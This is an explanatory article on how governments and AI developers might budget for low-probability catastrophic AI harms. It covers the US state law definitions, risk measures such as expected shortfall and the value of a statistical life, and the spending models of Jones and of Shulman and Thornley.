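# Budgeting for low-probability catastrophic AI harms

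## The budgeting problem and the measures used

Budgeting for low-probability catastrophic AI harms means deciding how much money to commit to the risk of accidents and attacks that AI could cause, which are unlikely in any given year but would do enormous damage. Governments face the question when they fund safety research, inspectors and emergency services. Companies that build the most capable models face it when they divide staff and computing power between safety and other work, buy insurance, and tell regulators and investors what could go wrong. The problem is older than AI, since bank supervisors, flood planners and nuclear operators also have to put figures on rare disasters, and most of the measures below come from fields like theirs.

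### What counts as catastrophic

Two US state laws supply a working definition of catastrophic AI harm. California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, covers "frontier models", general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would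 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York adopted the same definition as California after first setting a higher threshold for deaths. Its threshold for "critical harm" was 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages when Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two states' laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the same list of model behaviours. It also excludes any fall in share value from property damage, presumably because bad news alone can cut a large company's market value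 by $1 billion.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the $1 billion threshold applies to a "single incident", not to a yearly total. Ten thousand AI-assisted frauds of $200,000 each would cost $2 billion and fall outside the definition, though a sensible budget would have to count them.

People usually have one of three routes to catastrophe in mind. In misuse, a person uses a model to do harm they otherwise couldn't, such as making a pathogen or breaking into the controls of a power grid. In loss of control, a model acts in ways its developer and users did not intend and cannot stop. In correlated failure, many organisations depend on the same model, so one flaw makes them all fail at once. The state definitions fit the first two routes well but fit correlated failure badly. If a flaw corrupted the work of thousands of firms on the same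 day while people were nominally supervising, it would match none of the listed behaviours, however large the losses.

Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, lies at the far end of this range. A $2 billion cyberattack is catastrophic in law but does not threaten the species. Survivors of most catastrophes can compensate victims, rebuild and change the rules, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so a reserve fund is useless against it and only prevention helps.

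### Why a rare, severe loss is hard to budget for

Suppose that in any one year an AI activity has a 94.9% chance of causing no loss, a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. These figures are invented, but the $1 billion loss equals the statutory threshold.

Most years have no loss. The chance of a decade without any loss is about 59% (0.949 to the tenth power), and the chance of a decade without the $1 trillion loss is 99%. An official who set the budget from experience would therefore probably see, at most, the occasional $1 billion loss, and would on average put the yearly cost at about $50 million (5% of $1 billion). The true average is $1.05 billion, 21 times as much. Nearly all of that comes from an event with no precedent, and waiting for better data does not help much because a one-in-a-thousand-years event usually takes centuries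 to occur. The problem is worse for AI because the systems change so quickly that ten years without losses from older models are weak evidence about the next model.

Budgeting for the average loss can also leave far too little money when the large loss occurs. A fund that takes in exactly the average loss of $1.05 billion every year and pays for the smaller losses as they occur would grow by about $1 billion a year, ignoring interest. If the $1 trillion loss occurred after ten years, the fund would cover about 1% of it. The fund would need roughly a thousand years to cover all of it.

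Ordinary insurance avoids this trouble by pooling independent risks. If a million drivers each have an independent 1% chance of a $10,000 claim each year, the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of about $1 million, or 1% of the expected bill. In the three-outcome example, the standard deviation is about $31.6 billion, some thirty times the average loss. A budget equal to the average is therefore nearly right every year for the drivers' insurer, but for whoever carries the AI risk it is too large in almost every year and far too small in a year when a catastrophe happens.

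### Prevention, reserves and reporting

"Budget" covers several decisions here, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Prevention spending pays for work that lowers the chance or size of a harm, such as testing, security, monitoring and research. Its value depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the example, a programme that halved the chance of the $1 trillion loss, from 0.1% to 0.05% a year, would reduce average losses by $500 million a year. A larger total risk does not by itself justify a larger prevention budget, because the extra spending may not reduce the risk.

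Reserves, capital and insurance provide money to pay for losses after an event. They do little to change the probability of the event, apart from any incentive they give the holder to be careful. The relevant quantities are how large the loss could be and how likely it is to exceed the sum held. Money spent on prevention is gone, whereas a reserve is still there at the end of a year in which the event doesn't happen.

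Reporting means choosing what to tell regulators, lenders, investors and voters, and the state laws above impose some reporting duties on large developers. The choice of measure can mislead even when every statement is true. In the example, it is true both that "in 99% of years the loss will not exceed $1 billion" and that "there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $1 trillion loss."

### Expected cost

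Expected cost is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

Expected cost = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

where each L is a possible loss and each p is its probability over the period, usually a year. In the example:

(94.9% × $0) + (5% × $1 billion) + (0.1% × $1 trillion) = $0 + $50 million + $1 billion = $1.05 billion.

For harms that arise from repeated attempts, such as cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues use a version with one more factor. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts in a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the average harm of a success. They then add up the types and subtract the harm the same attacks would have caused without AI, which leaves the harm AI adds. Where an attack has several stages, the probability of success is the product of each stage's probability, given that the earlier stages succeeded, so small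 errors at each stage can add up to a large one. An attack with five stages succeeds about 3.1% of the time if each stage has a 50% chance, and about 7.8% of the time if each has a 60% chance. An analyst who estimates 60% for every stage when the true figure is 50% therefore overstates the probability of success by a factor of about 2.5.

The example's expected cost of $1.05 billion a year is a different quantity from the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, though the two are easy to confuse. No year in the example has a loss of $1.05 billion.

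### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks need to know how bad a bad year could be, and their supervisors have spent decades arguing over how to measure it. Value at risk is the loss that will not be exceeded with a stated probability. In symbols, where L is the loss and α is the probability, say 99%:

Value at risk = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ 1 − α.

In the example, the chance of losing more than $0 is 5.1%, which is above 1%, so $0 is too small. The chance of losing more than $1 billion is 0.1%, which is below 1%. The 99% value at risk is therefore $1 billion.

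Expected shortfall is the average loss in a chosen worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. The mathematicians Stanislav Uryasev and R. Tyrrell Rockafellar worked on it under the name "conditional value at risk" in Uryasev (1999), which also lists the names mean excess loss, mean shortfall and tail value at risk. The Basel Committee (2019), the international body that sets capital rules for banks, describes it as the average of all potential losses above the value at risk. That description works for losses that vary smoothly. Applied literally to the example, it gives $1 trillion because that is the only possible loss above $1 billion, even though it makes up only a tenth of the worst 1% of cases.

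Losses that come in lumps, as they do whenever analysts work from a handful of scenarios, need a more careful formula. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* is the paper that extends the measure to them, and *CVaR proxies for minimizing scenario-based value-at-risk* has a version that, with V for the value at risk, amounts to this:

Expected shortfall = [ (sum of p × L over all losses of at least V) − V × (P(L ≥ V) − (1 − α)) ] ÷ (1 − α).

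The subtraction takes out the part of the $1 billion outcome that lies outside the worst 1%. In billions of dollars, the sum over losses of at least $1 billion is 0.05 + 1 = 1.05. The chance of such a loss is 5.1%, which is 4.1 percentage points more than the 1% wanted, so the formula removes 1 × 0.041. That leaves 1.009, and dividing by 0.01 gives 100.9. A shorter way to see it is that the worst 1% of cases consists of 0.1 percentage points of $1 trillion losses and 0.9 percentage points of $1 billion losses:

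(0.1% × $1 trillion + 0.9% × $1 billion) ÷ 1% = $100.9 billion.

In 2016 the Basel Committee replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its market-risk rules so that capital would reflect the tail, meaning the rare, most severe losses. The table shows why a supervisor would want this. Each row changes one feature of the example but keeps the 5% chance of a $1 billion loss the same.

| Case | Expected cost | 99% value at risk | Expected shortfall, worst 1% |
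|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.05 billion | $1 billion | $100.9 billion |
| Worst loss is $3 trillion | $3.05 billion | $1 billion | $300.9 billion |
| Chance of the $1 trillion loss is 0.01% | $0.15 billion | $1 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Chance of the $1 trillion loss is 2% | $20.05 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |

Tripling the worst outcome would not change a developer's 99% value at risk, which stays at $1 billion until the chance of disaster passes 1% and then jumps a thousandfold. Expected shortfall responds to changes in both the size and the probability of the disaster, so any error in estimating the rarest event also affects it. The first and third rows differ only in whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and no record of past years could distinguish the two.

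### The value of a statistical life

All of this presupposes losses in dollars, while the harms that worry people most are deaths. US agencies convert one into the other with the value of a statistical life, the sum per death averted that they use to price small reductions in the risk of dying:

Value of a statistical life = willingness to pay for a reduction in risk ÷ the size of the reduction.

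*Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard derivation of the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $100 × 100,000 = $10 million for a reduction that prevents one death on average. The agency states that this figure does not measure what anyone would pay to prevent a certain death. *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions* applies the same calculation to a larger risk. If people would each pay $900 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is $9 million.

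Economists usually infer the value of a statistical life from people's behaviour rather than only asking them. Of the 26 estimates behind the EPA's figure, 21 come from labour markets, where they measure the extra pay workers accept for riskier jobs. The estimates range from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, and EPA (2024) takes a central value of $10.7 million in 2022 dollars. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), a page the department keeps up to date, gives a higher value of $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as the base year.

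If each death is valued at $10 million, the $1 trillion loss in the example is equivalent to 100,000 deaths with no property damage. At the Department of Transportation's figure of $14.2 million, it is equivalent to about 70,000. The same conversion makes the statutory thresholds look less arbitrary. Fifty deaths are equivalent to $500 million at the lower value and $710 million at the higher one, the same order of magnitude as the $1 billion threshold for property damage. New York's abandoned threshold of 100 deaths is equivalent to exactly $1 billion at $10 million per death.

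There is good reason to be wary of stretching the number this far, because it describes small changes in risk. The EPA's page is about regulations that cut a person's yearly risk by up to about 1 in 1,000. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk would, at the same rate, have to pay $1 million to avoid a 1-in-10 risk, and most people do not have $1 million. The studies behind the EPA's figure date from 1974 to 1991, and the EPA warns that applying a value from ordinary risks to catastrophic ones, or from voluntary risks to involuntary ones, may introduce bias. It does not know the size of the bias, or for some of these features even its direction, so it applies the default figure to all of them. The standard price does not count 100,000 deaths in one event as worse than 100,000 separate fatal accidents, so anyone who thinks they are worse has to make that case separately.

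### Five ways to turn the numbers into a budget

The three measures give very different budgets for the same risk. An official using expected cost would spend at most $1.05 billion a year on prevention, and only if it removed the whole risk. A treasurer using 99% value at risk would hold a reserve of $1 billion, which would be enough in 99.9% of years. Under expected shortfall, the reserve would rise to about $101 billion but still fall $899 billion short in the worst year.

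There are five views on how to decide what to spend on preventing such harms. Some economists would budget by expected cost, including Charles Jones, who has built a model of how much to spend on lowering AI's existential risk. They would count deaths as well as property damage, and spend until the next dollar averts less than a dollar of expected loss. Critics who accept the arithmetic but not this rule would give the worst outcomes extra weight, arguing that a loss too large for society to absorb is more than a thousand times as bad as a loss one-thousandth its size. Others would set fixed limits on risk, as regulators of some dangerous industries do. If the limit on a $1 trillion loss were 0.01% a year, the developer in the example would have to cut its risk tenfold or stop, however valuable the activity was.

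A more sceptical group refuses to base budgets on probabilities that nobody can check. Expected cost differs sevenfold between the first and third rows of the table, and the sceptics doubt that anyone can tell which row is right. The remaining view would make developers and insurers bear the cost of the harm and let them decide how much to spend. A firm that must pay for its disasters has reason to estimate them honestly and prevent them cheaply, but few firms, if any, could pay $1 trillion.

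Part of this disagreement is about values: how much worse one huge loss is than many small ones, whether any benefit can justify a given chance of mass death, and who should pay. The rest depends on evidence about how likely and how large the losses are, how much a given amount of safety spending reduces risk, and whether any of the five views could be put into practice with current budgets and risk reports.

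## The case for budgeting by expected cost

Supporters of budgeting by expected cost would treat a catastrophe like any other hazard. They claim that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending far more on catastrophic AI risk than governments do now, even if officials count only people alive today and value their lives as they do when writing road-safety rules.

The argument predates today's AI systems. Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, made a version of it in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), as did Jason Matheny in his article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) credits both with using the value of life to show that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid existential risks. Posner also warned that if the loss of all future people counts as overwhelmingly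 bad, the argument justifies almost any sacrifice today for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. Later supporters have mostly tried to make the case without counting future people.

### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines one representative person who must divide an income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. AI arrives whatever the person does. Extinction either happens or does not happen, once, at the end of a first period of perhaps ten years. The person chooses the split that gives the largest value of

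u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, subject to c + x = y.

Here y is income, c is consumption, x is spending on mitigation and u(c) is the person's benefit, or utility, from consumption. The probability of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if extinction does not happen, and β discounts it because it comes later.

At the best split, the last dollar spent on mitigation does as much good as the last dollar of consumption:

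u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

The left side is the benefit of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that one more dollar buys, multiplied by the discounted value of the life at stake. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c gives

x/c = [−δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x)] × δ(x) × [β × V ÷ (u′(c) × c)].

If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, x/c equals s/(1 − s), and the equation becomes

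s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

In this equation, effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of one person's yearly consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption is $56,000 a person, that multiple is about 180.

Jones puts cautious guesses into the equation. He supposes that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of itself, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. He takes 1% as the risk over the next two decades. The result is

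0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

which he reads as a case for spending at least 1.8% of GDP. Because the factors multiply, a risk of 0.1% would give the same answer if spending were ten times as effective.

### The Covid comparison

Jones supports the result by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If AI poses a risk at least that large, he suggests, spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

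He puts limited weight on the pandemic analogy. The pandemic was short, and he says there is little sense that 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up. His 2020 paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and found that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. At the standard value of $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3% risk of death is worth $30,000 to each person, while 4% of GDP per person is about $3,400. Either Americans did far too little, or the standard value overstates what they will give up for their safety. The comparison also doesn't show what the 4% achieved, since 1.3 million Americans died anyway.

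In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a conference discussion of Jones's paper, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York notes a further difference between Covid and AI risk. Covid killed identifiable individuals and the costs of the response were well defined, whereas the AI risk is more speculative and it is less clear what "investing" against it would consist of. He suggests climate change as another parallel, and puts current US spending on climate mitigation and prevention at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP.

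### Results of the model

The rough calculation treats effectiveness as a fixed number, but the first dollars spent on a problem usually do more than later ones. For the full model Jones therefore specifies how risk responds to money:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, so even unlimited spending leaves (1 − φ) × δ₀. The parameter α sets how quickly the removable risk falls as spending rises. Jones calculates α from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if society spent an entire year's GDP on the problem. If the risk comes due in T years, α = −T × ln(1 − ξ), or very roughly ξ × T.

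His baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, and ten years to act. It also sets ξ to one half, which means that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total from 1% to 0.75%. The model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. With α at about 6.9, the remaining risk is then 0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.9 × 0.158), or 0.67%. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes.

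| Assumption changed | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| The risk comes due in 20 years, not 10 | 10.2 | 0.62% |

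Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn uniformly at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending nothing was best in 33.1% of runs, and spending at least 1% of GDP was best in 65.1%. With risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs in which spending nothing was best fell to 12.8%. These results depend on the ranges he chose and are not evidence about how likely any of the values are.

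### When the best budget is zero

In a third of the runs the model's best budget is nothing, which may seem odd when human extinction is at stake. The reason is that a dollar spent on safety that barely reduces the risk is a dollar lost from consumption. Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar of mitigation does less good than a dollar of consumption. At x = 0 the risk function falls at the rate α × φ × δ₀, so the condition is

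u′(y) > α × φ × δ₀ × β × V.

Dividing by u′(y) and using the approximation for α, Jones simplifies this to

ξ × T × WTP < 1,

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is what it would be worth to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of income. To find it he takes a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. When the risk comes due in ten years, that person will have 30 years left, so he scales the $10 million down to $7.5 million, and after discounting the sum comes to about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is then worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of income.

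At the baseline, the left side of the condition is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar returns about three dollars. If money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, or if ξ were five times smaller, the left side would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, which gives 0.3, or if the risk, the removable share and ξ were all halved, which gives 0.375. A low risk therefore defeats the argument only if it is very low or the means of reducing it are also weak.

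### The cost of ten years' spending

The model's percentages look too high when checked against Jones's own figures. Removing the entire 1% risk is worth 1.2 years of income to the representative person (1% × 120). Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about 0.4 years. Someone who applied the value of life directly would therefore reject that spending.

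The likely cause is a mismatch of time units. The formula counts the risk reduction from all ten years of spending, which is why T appears in ξ × T, and it measures the value of life in years of consumption. But it counts the consumption that people give up for only one year. Counting all ten years divides the left side of the zero-spending condition by ten, from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget at the baseline becomes zero.

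Risk and the value of life enter the formula only as a product, so dividing either by ten has the same effect. The table's figures would therefore be right for risks ten times as large. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% should spend 15.8% of income a year, and someone who puts it at 5% should spend 8.3%. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites had median answers of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But for someone who puts the chance at 1%, the case now depends on spending being more effective than the baseline assumes.

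The rough calculation needs the same correction. With an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life valued at $10 million, it justifies spending $1,000 per person (0.01 × 1% × $10 million) over the whole period. Spread over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or about 0.18% of consumption instead of 1.8%. For 340 million Americans, it still comes to $34 billion a year.

In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones kept the same results but closed with a more modest figure, saying that it was straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. The break-even point can be calculated without his model. The spending comes to $1 trillion over ten years, and 340 million lives at $10 million each are worth $3,400 trillion, so the programme would have to reduce the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%. At Jones's baseline effectiveness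 it would reduce the risk by only about 0.011 points, so it would have to work more than twice as well as he assumes to break even.

The work also appeared as a chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, in a University of Chicago Press volume. Its abstract keeps the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. The only substantive change from the working paper's abstract is that many experts are now described as concerned about "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade.

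### Shulman and Thornley's package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make the case in the form a US agency would use, asking whether a particular package of measures is worth its price rather than modelling the best possible budget. They cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and they define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, far above the 50-death threshold in the state laws.

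They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Ord reached the figure for AI by multiplying a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Treating the three risks as independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is

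1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) = 17%.

If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance per decade is

1 − 0.83^(1/10) = 1.85%.

A catastrophe that killed 5 billion people out of a population of at most 9 billion would kill at least five in nine. With a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe over the decade, an American's risk of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85% = 1.03%. About 6.45% of Americans will die of something else first, which lowers the risk to roughly 1%. Shulman and Thornley estimate that this is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident.

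These inputs are one philosopher's judgements, and the constant risk per decade is a simplifying assumption. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the danger from AI may lie more than a decade away. They argue that their conclusion holds as long as the risk is above some low level, and that better preparation in later decades may offset part of the difference in risk.

The package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they list add up to $319.6 billion.

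| Measure | Ten-year cost |
|---|---|
| US pandemic preparedness, at the level of the Biden administration's 2023 budget request | $176.4 billion |
| A US network to detect new pathogens in waterways and wastewater | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | $10 billion |

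They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the risk. To defend the figure, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that differ in the ways we are uncertain about our own, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This explains what 0.1 points means, but it is not evidence that the package would achieve it.

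The benefits follow from the price that agencies put on a life. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, $7 million, and the highest of the discount rates that federal reviewers used, 7% a year. They also suppose that the government pays everything up front and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade:

0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death

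0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that cut, a 3% discount rate and each life valued at $11.8 million, the benefits exceed $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. These figures exclude the lives of non-Americans.

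### Future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, have a simpler argument for spending on existential risk. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so even a very small cut in its probability has enormous expected value. Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they reject this argument as a basis for government policy.

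One reason is that many people do not accept that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Another is that a government that did accept this would have reason to go beyond sensible precautions. It would have reason to pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies, to build sealed colonies whose residents trained to restart civilisation, and to cut Social Security and medical care to fund these measures. Most citizens would refuse, so no democratic government could sustain the policy. Shulman and Thornley also object to a mixed method that they find in Matheny's article, in which an analyst counts future lives when estimating a measure's cost-effectiveness and then compares the result with the thresholds that governments set for ordinary programmes. A government that funded everything that passed this test would again spend more than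 most of its citizens would accept.

They argue that little is lost by leaving future people out of the calculation, because the best measures against extinction also save many lives now and because each additional measure reduces risk by less. They illustrate the second point with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people this decade, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of the outbreak, and an early-warning network would halve the chance that the outbreak became a catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only another 0.25.

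The government can still account for citizens' concern for the future by budgeting according to what they would willingly pay. Shulman and Thornley calculate that if each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects, such as refuges, that do little for people alive today.

Jones accounts for future people by adding their welfare to V. He supposes that the present generation cares about one future generation of the same size, whose members each have twice the remaining life of today's average American. This triples the value at stake, which raises best spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP and cuts the share of simulations with zero spending from 33.1% to 15.0%. After the correction for ten years' costs, even the tripled value is not quite enough to justify any spending at the baseline, since the first dollar would return about 90 cents on his approximation.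 A longtermist would give future people much more weight, and a large enough weight always justifies spending more.

### Average and marginal returns

A package that passes a cost-benefit test can still contain a great deal of waste. In the running example, a programme that halved the yearly chance of the $1 trillion loss from 0.1% to 0.05% was worth $500 million a year. Suppose it costs $300 million, and the first $100 million averts $450 million of expected loss. The other $200 million then averts only $50 million. The programme as a whole passes, with benefits 1.7 times its costs, but an official who assessed each part separately would cut the $200 million.

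Shulman and Thornley's ratio of 1.6 has this weakness, which matters especially for AI. About 94% of the listed cost is for pandemic measures, and only 3% is for AI. The pandemic measures can also pass a cost-benefit test on their own. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. History gives a rough frequency for pandemics of that size, but there is no comparable record for AI. The package's ratio therefore gives little information about whether the AI money is well spent.

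The AI portion, however, has to meet a much lower standard. If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion breaks even with a cut of 0.0015 points, or about 1 in 65,000. Supporters can fairly say that it would be strange if ten years of research on controlling AI systems achieved less. But they cannot extend this reasoning to larger sums, because the next $10 billion might fund fewer good researchers and weaker projects.

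Money could even do harm. In response to Jones's argument, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (a factor of more than 1,000) wrote that people who work on the problem often accuse one another of making it worse, and that $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's risk function assumes that more money always lowers the risk, so it excludes this possibility.

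### From small risks to the death of everyone

A 1% risk of death spread over ten years is 1 in 1,000 a year, about the largest change that the EPA's guidance on the value of a statistical life covers. Shulman and Thornley's package involves a smaller change, reducing each American's risk by about 1 in 18,000 a year. The standard value is harder to apply when people defend large budgets by pointing to large risks. It implies that avoiding a 10% risk is worth $1 million to each person, which is about twelve years of GDP per person.

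Jones's model addresses part of this problem because each dollar matters more as people become poorer. Someone who has given up 15.8% of consumption values the next dollar about 40% more than before, which limits spending. The model does not correct V, which Jones still takes from the price of small risks, but the budget stays above 5% of GDP when he values a life at $5 million.

Adding up individual deaths may also be the wrong way to value extinction. The economist Judith Chevalier, who wrote the published comment on Jones's chapter, tests the method on asteroid defence in *Existential AI risk* (2025). She estimates that US asteroid defence has cost at most $3 billion and has halved the annual risk, about 2.4 in a million, that an impact destroys the country or a large part of it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 1.2 in 100,000, which for 340 million people is about 4,100 expected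 lives saved, at roughly $0.75 million each. Under Jones's method, each life would be valued at $7.5 million, which would have justified spending about $30 billion.

Chevalier's estimate depends on her guess that the programme halved the risk and on the assumption that each dollar was equally effective, and she accepts that other assumptions would raise the implied value. The more important question is whether low spending shows that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or that they cannot judge very small probabilities well enough to press for more. Chevalier raises both possibilities. The second seems more plausible, because only 9% of American adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA should not work on asteroid defence. If so, the low spending is an example of the underspending that Jones and Shulman and Thornley criticise, and it does not refute their valuation.

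Chevalier's other point is harder to answer. Preventing extinction protects everyone, so each government has reason to let others pay for it, and some might develop AI faster if the United States held back. Jones's model has a single representative person and no rival countries. Shulman and Thornley avoid part of the problem by counting only American lives, so the United States gains from their package even if no other country contributes. They also see room for joint funding. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would bring the United States only $646 billion of benefit, but it would be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. Neither approach helps if other governments respond by taking more risk.

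### Benefits lost by slowing AI

In Jones's 2025 model, spending on safety has no effect on how fast AI improves, since income grows at the same rate whatever the person spends. But Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, arguing that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that people will not do this because AI is too valuable. If he is right, the cost of mitigation includes the growth and medical advances it would delay.

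Jones had already studied that trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that became a journal article in 2024. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but would carry a one-time chance of killing everyone, and he asks how large a chance people should accept. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, however rich people already are, they should accept a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, which economists describe as greater risk aversion, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less, because people who already live well gain more from extra years of life than from further consumption.

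The results change again if AI also cures diseases. In Jones's summary of the study, even people in the most risk-averse case would accept a risk of about 25% if AI cut mortality rates in half. Death from cancer is as bad for a person as death caused by AI, so what matters to them is their total chance of dying. Added years of life also do not lose value as they accumulate, as added consumption does.

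Delay is a problem for anyone who defends large safety budgets by counting only people now alive, because it would harm those same people. On Shulman and Thornley's figure, 6.45% of Americans will die of ordinary causes over the next decade. If AI would halve those deaths, a year's delay would raise the average American's risk of death by about 0.32 percentage points, almost exactly the 0.33 points that Jones's baseline budget removes. On these assumptions, if a safety programme achieved as much as his but delayed AI by a year, people would have paid for it and their chances of survival would be about the same.

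Growiec and Prettner (2025) studied the same trade-off in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In their online summary of the paper, they conclude that a representative individual would devote very large resources to avoiding extinction, and in some cases would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

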